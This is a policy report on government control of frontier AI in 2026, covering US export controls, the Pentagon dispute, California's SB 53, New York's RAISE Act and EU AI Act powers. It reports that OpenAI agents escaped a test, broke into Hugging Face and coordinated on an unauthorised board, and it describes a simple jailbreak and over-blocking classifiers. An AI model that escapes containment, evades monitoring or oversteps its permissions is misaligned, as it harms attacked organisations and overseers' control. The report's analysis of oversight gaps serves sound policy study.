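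Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter, however, covered all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

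The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.

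Control of outputs is more debatable. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs.

The legal basis is weakest for controlling all access. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

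The government's best reply is that remote use can transfer a model's abilities to a foreign company through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the deemed export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program even though an expert could, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of distillation should not count either. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies were distilling its models, so this comparison is not decisive. But because distillation takes so many questions, it could justify limits on heavy users and hardly justifies a ban on every foreign user.

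Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the case ended after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) noted.

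### Foreign staff and internal use

Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment as well as sales. For two weeks those employees could not lawfully use either model without a licence. They regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

But the restriction depended on who was using the model, not on what the model was doing. American staff could lawfully have continued to use it to write code or train its successor. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals. Under a letter like Lutnick's, the 400 would have to stop using the model, but the other 600 could give it the same work. The rule might not cover an agent that worked without any foreign national's involvement, since the rule concerns releasing technology to a person.

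The restriction could even make a model less safe. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that, on a broad reading, a developer might also need licences for foreign employees who build or maintain its AI infrastructure. Under that reading, a government could act against a system the developer never sells, such as the internal model that OpenAI named as the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Officials would still have to know the system existed, and Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 only because Anthropic had released it.

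### How strong the evidence was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described the technique as three words, "Fix this code".

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had revealed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had only allowed routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers usually blocked as a precaution.

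Moussouris also told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what Amazon's report justified, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. She is a credible judge because she has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, although Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. The open letter's signatories carry less weight on this point because most had probably not read the report.

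The government's case was partly about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. This part of the case concerned whether Anthropic could be trusted, and the officials making it were already suspicious of the company.

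Some of that distrust arose over access to an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access after the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, so Amazon's report may have been more the trigger for the controls than the underlying reason for them.

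The government's technical argument depends on how capable the underlying model is. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. A user who gets past Fable 5's safeguards could reach much greater abilities than one who gets past a weaker model's. Anthropic's tests showed that this jailbreak did not reach those abilities, but they could not rule out that a later one would, and the company expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

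Whether the order was reasonable depends mainly on how likely a small breach was to lead to a large one within days. Anthropic pointed out that its safeguards had several layers and that thousands of hours of attacks had not produced a universal jailbreak. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the testing centre did such evaluations, but its tests before the shutdown reportedly had little influence on the decision.

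Lutnick's officials fell between the informed and ignorant principals that Aghion and Tirole describe. They had one finding, from a company with its own commercial interests, and less than a day to judge how much it mattered.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has publicly reported the centre's opinion, and a US official described the first changes less favourably.

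On 30 June Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access, before broad release, to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's technical staff;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the new safeguards built in response;
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
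- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The second commitment addresses the June problem most directly. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told Bessent, so if Anthropic had had a clear duty to pass on such reports, the government might have heard about it from Anthropic first, along with its assessment. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it considered this one minor.

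To reduce such disagreements, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored high on ease, since it needed only a simple request, and low on going beyond existing tools, since weaker models did the same. People could still disagree about how to weigh those scores.

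The first commitment depends on broad release, so, like the 30-day window in Trump's order, it does not cover internal models. Lutnick still obtained more than that voluntary arrangement entitled him to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and had strong reasons to avoid another shutdown.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

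Four months earlier, the same administration had tried to force a different concession from Anthropic, and the company had refused. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

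On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert national security systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

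Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might manipulate its software if the company disliked how the military used it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The evidence suggested otherwise. Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms, which it could not enforce technically. It also could not see directly how the military used its model, so the government, unusually, knew more about the model's use than the developer did.

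A federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. It also found that Hegseth's designation broke the supply-chain law. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. The ruling left the Defense Department free to choose another supplier.

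Anthropic was also fighting a separate case over the designation in a federal court in Washington, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

| | Supply-chain designation | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 February and 3 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Stated danger | Anthropic might sabotage its own software | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
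| Measure | Federal agencies and defence contractors must stop dealing with Anthropic | Licence for any foreign person's access |
| What the government wanted | Claude without restrictions on military use | The models offline until Anthropic fixed the safeguards |
| Anthropic's response | Refused, then sued | Complied within hours, then negotiated |
| Outcome | A court found it unlawful after six months | The department lifted it after 18 days, before any ruling |

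### Legal limits and blunt tools

The two cases show that the strength of a demand's legal basis does not determine whether a developer gives way. In both, the administration stretched a law written for another purpose. The supply-chain measures threatened Anthropic's business far beyond its military contracts, but the company kept its two restrictions. The export letter also had doubtful legal support, yet Anthropic complied on the first evening. The outcomes probably differed because of what Anthropic stood to lose in each case and how directly the government could enforce its demand. Agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would have meant giving up a principle permanently. Obeying Lutnick meant a period offline, while defying him would have risked criminal penalties from the first foreign user.

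The June order's speed also protected it from the courts. A court needed six months to overturn the supply-chain designation. Even if the June controls were unlawful, the government got the changes it wanted in 18 days, and the one customer who sued no longer had an ongoing grievance. A government can therefore exceed its mandate for as long as a challenge takes, if the company would rather negotiate than fight. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had skipped the interagency process and public notice that the 2018 act requires. They also asked what evidence he had relied on and what Anthropic would have to do for him to lift the controls.

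Such unchecked power may help in an emergency, but it makes errors and favouritism hard to correct. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, which raised suspicion that the order was a punishment. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. The public cannot easily judge who is right, because the administration neither published its evidence nor imposed similar controls on other developers.

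The June order was also broader than the problem it addressed. The administration objected to one weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but no law let officials order Anthropic to repair it. They could regulate exports, so they restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, knowing that everybody would lose both. They had no narrower option for Mythos 5 either, although only selected partners had access to it and Amazon had found the weakness in Fable 5.

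Days before the June order, Amodei argued for a law that would let the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. His company complained that the order lacked the transparent, technically grounded process such a law should have. Officials with the power to block models could at least demand a specific repair and set a deadline.

### Later use of the same power

No other letter of this kind to a frontier developer seems to have become public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the bureau sends these letters privately. The June letter became known mainly because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two models had disappeared. A letter restricting an unreleased model would not disrupt customers in this way.

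The administration has instead used the power as a threat. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order, according to S&P Global. Participation is voluntary on paper, but Kessler was telling developers what might happen if they declined, and his bureau had just taken a competitor's model offline.

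OpenAI had by then agreed to its restricted rollout of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. The public record does not show how far the order against Anthropic influenced that decision. An unnamed person familiar with the June events told Axios that the lasting effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House."

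## California's reporting law and its rules on internal use

The warning that led to the June order came from outside Anthropic. No outsider could give such a warning about a model that only a developer's own staff use. California has tried to fill this gap by making the largest developers report regularly on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) requires companies to give the state information but does not let the state stop a model.

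### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed a stricter law, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 1047 included rules on third-party audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis comparing the two bills noted that SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

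SB 53 follows the "trust, but verify" approach of an expert group that Newsom convened. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the change in July 2025. Companies write and publish their own safety rules and report on risks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those rules. The law drops the audits and the shutdown requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) attributed the weaker text to industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

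### What developers must publish and report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An Assembly committee had first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, to spare smaller startups.

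The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

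Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague.

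When a developer makes a new model available to third parties, it must publish a report on the model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A model used only internally requires no public report, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it has chosen "another reasonable schedule". In the earlier hypothetical example, in which officials needed 45 days to act on a report, moving from quarterly to half-yearly summaries would shift the worst-case effective point of no return from 15 to 105 days before first use.

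Another weakness is that the law requires companies to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. A company that examines its internal models less closely has less to report. Two lawyers from the research organisation LawAI warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) that this kind of rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly.

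Incident reports have firmer deadlines. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

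The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

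*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of protected employees. For example, the unnamed OpenAI employees who said they had known for weeks about the takeover of a German wiki would have SB 53's own protections only if managing such risks was part of their job, and those protections would not cover talking to a journalist. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation. But if SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the takeover, the company did not violate it by staying silent.

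Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty does not apply to them.

### Applying the law to the Hugging Face breach

The law defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and meeting any one of them is enough:

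- **Weights:** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophe:** "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

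Arnold and Llerena conclude that the clauses on weights, catastrophe and loss of control did not apply to the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. All three clauses require actual harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents' conduct matched the law's description of a catastrophic risk, since they acted without meaningful oversight when they attacked a company and they evaded their developer's control, but the harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

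The remaining category is deception, which applies only if every condition is met. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving the company. But they may simply have used every means available without hiding it. METR later found that they exchanged messages on a board they had no permission to use, which is stronger evidence of subverting controls than of deception.

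Commentators disagree about the condition on evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading is more natural because the exclusion mentions only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior".

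The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Greater hacking ability raises the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach caused limited financial damage. One could reasonably argue that the breach meets the requirement, because hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions is a small version of the autonomous cyberattack the law describes. However, the developer decides first and has little reason to choose the stricter reading. The state also concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

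Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to greater danger, without the details a report would provide.

In this case the gap caused officials little delay. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, while a 15-day deadline would have run until 4 August. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The gap would matter more if a company preferred not to disclose an incident.

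The weights clause has a more worrying gap. The theft of a model's weights would not by itself require a report if nobody was injured, even though the developer could never get the copy back. Oddly, the same law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also covers weight theft causing property damage.

### Calls to amend the law

Wiener's public view of the law changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that it was still strong and that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Pho reported that in September Wiener called signing the narrower law a mistake and said Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

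OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 on 21 August. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI developer to do so, and had once opposed the law. It proposed requiring "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI uses "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The company also wants stronger protections throughout development to stop models from circumventing internal security.

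The monitoring duty would probably cover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find. However, OpenAI's narrow definition would leave out a model that corrupted its successor's training data, because no outside organisation would lose information. It would probably also leave out the Anthropic model that filed visa applications through a public form. A duty to monitor helps officials only if the developer must also report what it finds.

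OpenAI's request was poorly timed. The legislative session ended ten days later, on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. By the end of September, Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, including legislation on AI auditing, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026).

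As far as is publicly known, none of these bills changed the definition of a critical safety incident. In a November report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to ensure. On 18 November the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would go beyond SB 53, which lets each company write its own.

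SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year and recommend whether to update them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The required review does not cover the definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal deployment

Six months before the breach, Kwon and Casper examined how well regulation covers AI systems that companies use only internally. They compared SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. All four had some form of each of the three gaps they looked for. Because they studied legal texts, most of them new, their paper shows where a developer could escape oversight but not how many developers do.

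SB 53 calls for companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but it does not specify whether that depends on the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. If 20 researchers try a new model, 200 engineers then start using it, and it eventually writes most of the company's code, the company decides when its use became extensive. The federal bill would oblige developers of advanced systems to take part in a government evaluation programme, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model, which would have little effect on a company with no plans to release it.

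The rules also rely on assessments at fixed moments, although the systems keep changing. Customers want a stable product, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company's own criteria treat each adjustment as minor, it need not disclose anything before its next quarterly summary. They also warn that several models working together can behave in ways that none would alone. For example, a test of a single agent would probably not have revealed the behaviour of the agents that organised themselves on an unauthorised message board in July.

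Regulators cannot check what they are told because they receive only summaries of the companies' assessments. California does not require developers to register, so the state must work out which companies the law covers. Incident reports describe failures but do not show officials what normal internal use looks like.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and reached a similar conclusion, calling the law "foundational but limited". The score depends on the principles chosen, so the specific loopholes Kwon and Casper identified are more useful to anyone rewriting the law.

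### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's, and they also use the word "extensively" without defining it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News, a New York public broadcaster.

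| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule | Quarterly |
| Registration | None | With the Department of Financial Services, renewed every two years |
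| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act |
| Geographic limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

New York's reporting deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen outside all three laws. New York also requires developers to register. The state will therefore have a list of those it oversees, but not of the models they use internally. Registration helps with developers that never come forward, but California's whistleblower rules are the better safeguard against a company that conceals an incident.

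### What companies could disclose about internal models

SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks of using their models internally but leaves the content of the summaries largely up to them. In an April 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed four categories of questions that such reports should answer.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of computing power that internal models use |
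| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of the change to training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; whether staff have tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond |

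They recognise that a company may not answer everything, so they give priority to four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models surpass its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. These are sensible choices. If OpenAI had reported before July that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than its public ones, and that it was testing such models with reduced safeguards, officials could have asked, before any incident, how it kept them contained.

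Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate regular report to a section in the system card that accompanies a release, because a system card would miss internal work unconnected to a particular release, such as using one model to evaluate others. They propose a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. This would narrow the second gap Kwon and Casper identify, between fixed assessments and changing systems, but somebody would still have to decide which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues also take up a suggestion to require an update whenever a change invalidates the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. A company could then confirm an old report if little had changed.

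### Who reads the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services, whose main job is to coordinate the response to disasters, must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. Legislators did not set a minimum number of staff for this work or require technical expertise.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, argues that the choices the Office of Emergency Services makes now will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report lists choices such as which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in their frameworks and how to sort information about incidents. Michael Chen, one of its 13 authors, now works at the office, which is an encouraging sign of expertise but does not show how many other specialists the office has.

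SB 53 sorts incidents only by whether death or serious injury is imminent. Developers report urgent cases to whichever authority is appropriate, which may not be the office, and have 15 days to report everything else. The office would have to decide which of those other reports need an expert's attention the same day. A report that an unreleased model had broken out of containment might need it, even if nobody was in physical danger.

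Ziosi and her co-authors say that the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims about risk, but its text mostly supports Kwon and Casper's more sceptical reading. The attorney general can sue a company for making a materially false statement or violating its own framework, and the lawsuit could uncover documents. But someone must first have grounds to suspect a violation, probably from a whistleblower, a journalist or a public failure. The Carnegie authors themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

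Information must also reach someone who can act on it. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law gives no such permission for the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information about threats to national security. The federal government has shown that it can take a model offline, but SB 53 gives California no power to do so. California may therefore hold the most useful early warnings while having less power than the federal government to act on them.

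Foreign governments are not on the list of recipients either. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to California within 15 days of recording it internally, California would have received the report by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the law does not provide for California to pass it directly to Australia.

Federal rules could also reduce the information California receives. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule does not require reports to California. If the Super Intelligence Force's new reporting system qualified, developers could choose to report only to the federal government. The information would then reach the more powerful government, but California would depend on what federal officials chose to share. Wiener argues that SB 53 would make a good national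 standard, and he called President Trump's December 2025 order discouraging state AI laws "outrageous" (Broadband Breakfast).

### Cost, secrecy and trust

One argument against reporting duties is that they take safety teams away from safety work and distract companies that are responding to a breach. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and the four items in an incident report add little work. More detailed reports would cost more. Charnock and colleagues expect the main expense to be the first inventory of internal models, after which developers could reuse material they already prepare for system cards. This is plausible, but they did not measure the costs.

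Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice quickly and a full report once the emergency is over. They would also allow more relaxed deadlines for events like the Hugging Face breach. That seems too lenient, at least for the first notice, because other agents may be misbehaving in the same way while officials wait. SB 53 already lets a company amend its first report, so a prompt notice doesn't have to be complete.

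Secrecy is a more serious concern. A report describing a company's monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it. Details about computing power could reveal a company's plans to competitors, and news that one company was devoting much more of it to AI research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors through secure channels. SB 53 similarly lets companies redact their published documents and exempts the reports they send to the state from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get only an annual summary of incidents, without company names.

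This protection also prevents outsiders from correcting misleading reports, because they never see them. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face breach, independent researchers and even employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions in public. A confidential report to an emergency office would not have drawn on their expertise.

Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check its reports. But they think companies have only a weak incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold the written reports against them. This argument is strongest when the truth eventually comes out. Customers may disprove a false claim about a public model within a week of its release, but evidence against a false claim about an internal model might never emerge. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a company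 with billions in revenue, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Even an honest summary leaves out problems that the company has not discovered, as the Medicare case showed. Arnold and Llerena would let officials investigate after an incident and use outside auditors to help establish the facts. But an investigation that begins only after a report would not uncover problems the company has missed, so someone independent would also have to check the records before anything appears wrong.

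## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union can both collect reports about a model and stop it, at least on paper, whereas California can only collect reports. The EU's AI Act, agreed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models as well as the products that companies build with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Article 88 gives these powers to the Commission alone, so a national regulator worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act.

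### What the Commission may do

The strictest duties apply to providers (the Act's word for developers) of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

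The Commission may:

- request documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it (Article 92);
- demand that a provider comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed (Article 93);
- demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market (also Article 93);
- fine a provider (Article 101).

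The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

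The Commission's full powers will not extend to models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From the first request to a fine

A case usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline.

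If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also evaluate a model directly to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then issues a decision specifying the access it needs and a time limit.

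Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, that access may include the weights, the computers that run the model and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. The European Commission's *Article 92* obliges the provider to supply the access, whereas the British and American testing bodies depend on consent.

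After an evaluation, the Commission may demand changes. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it, unless the matter is urgent. The company can also offer commitments, and if the Commission accepts them and makes them binding, it may close the case.

To fine a company, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer in writing. It can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts then have one week to ask the Commission to release further documents to the company. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

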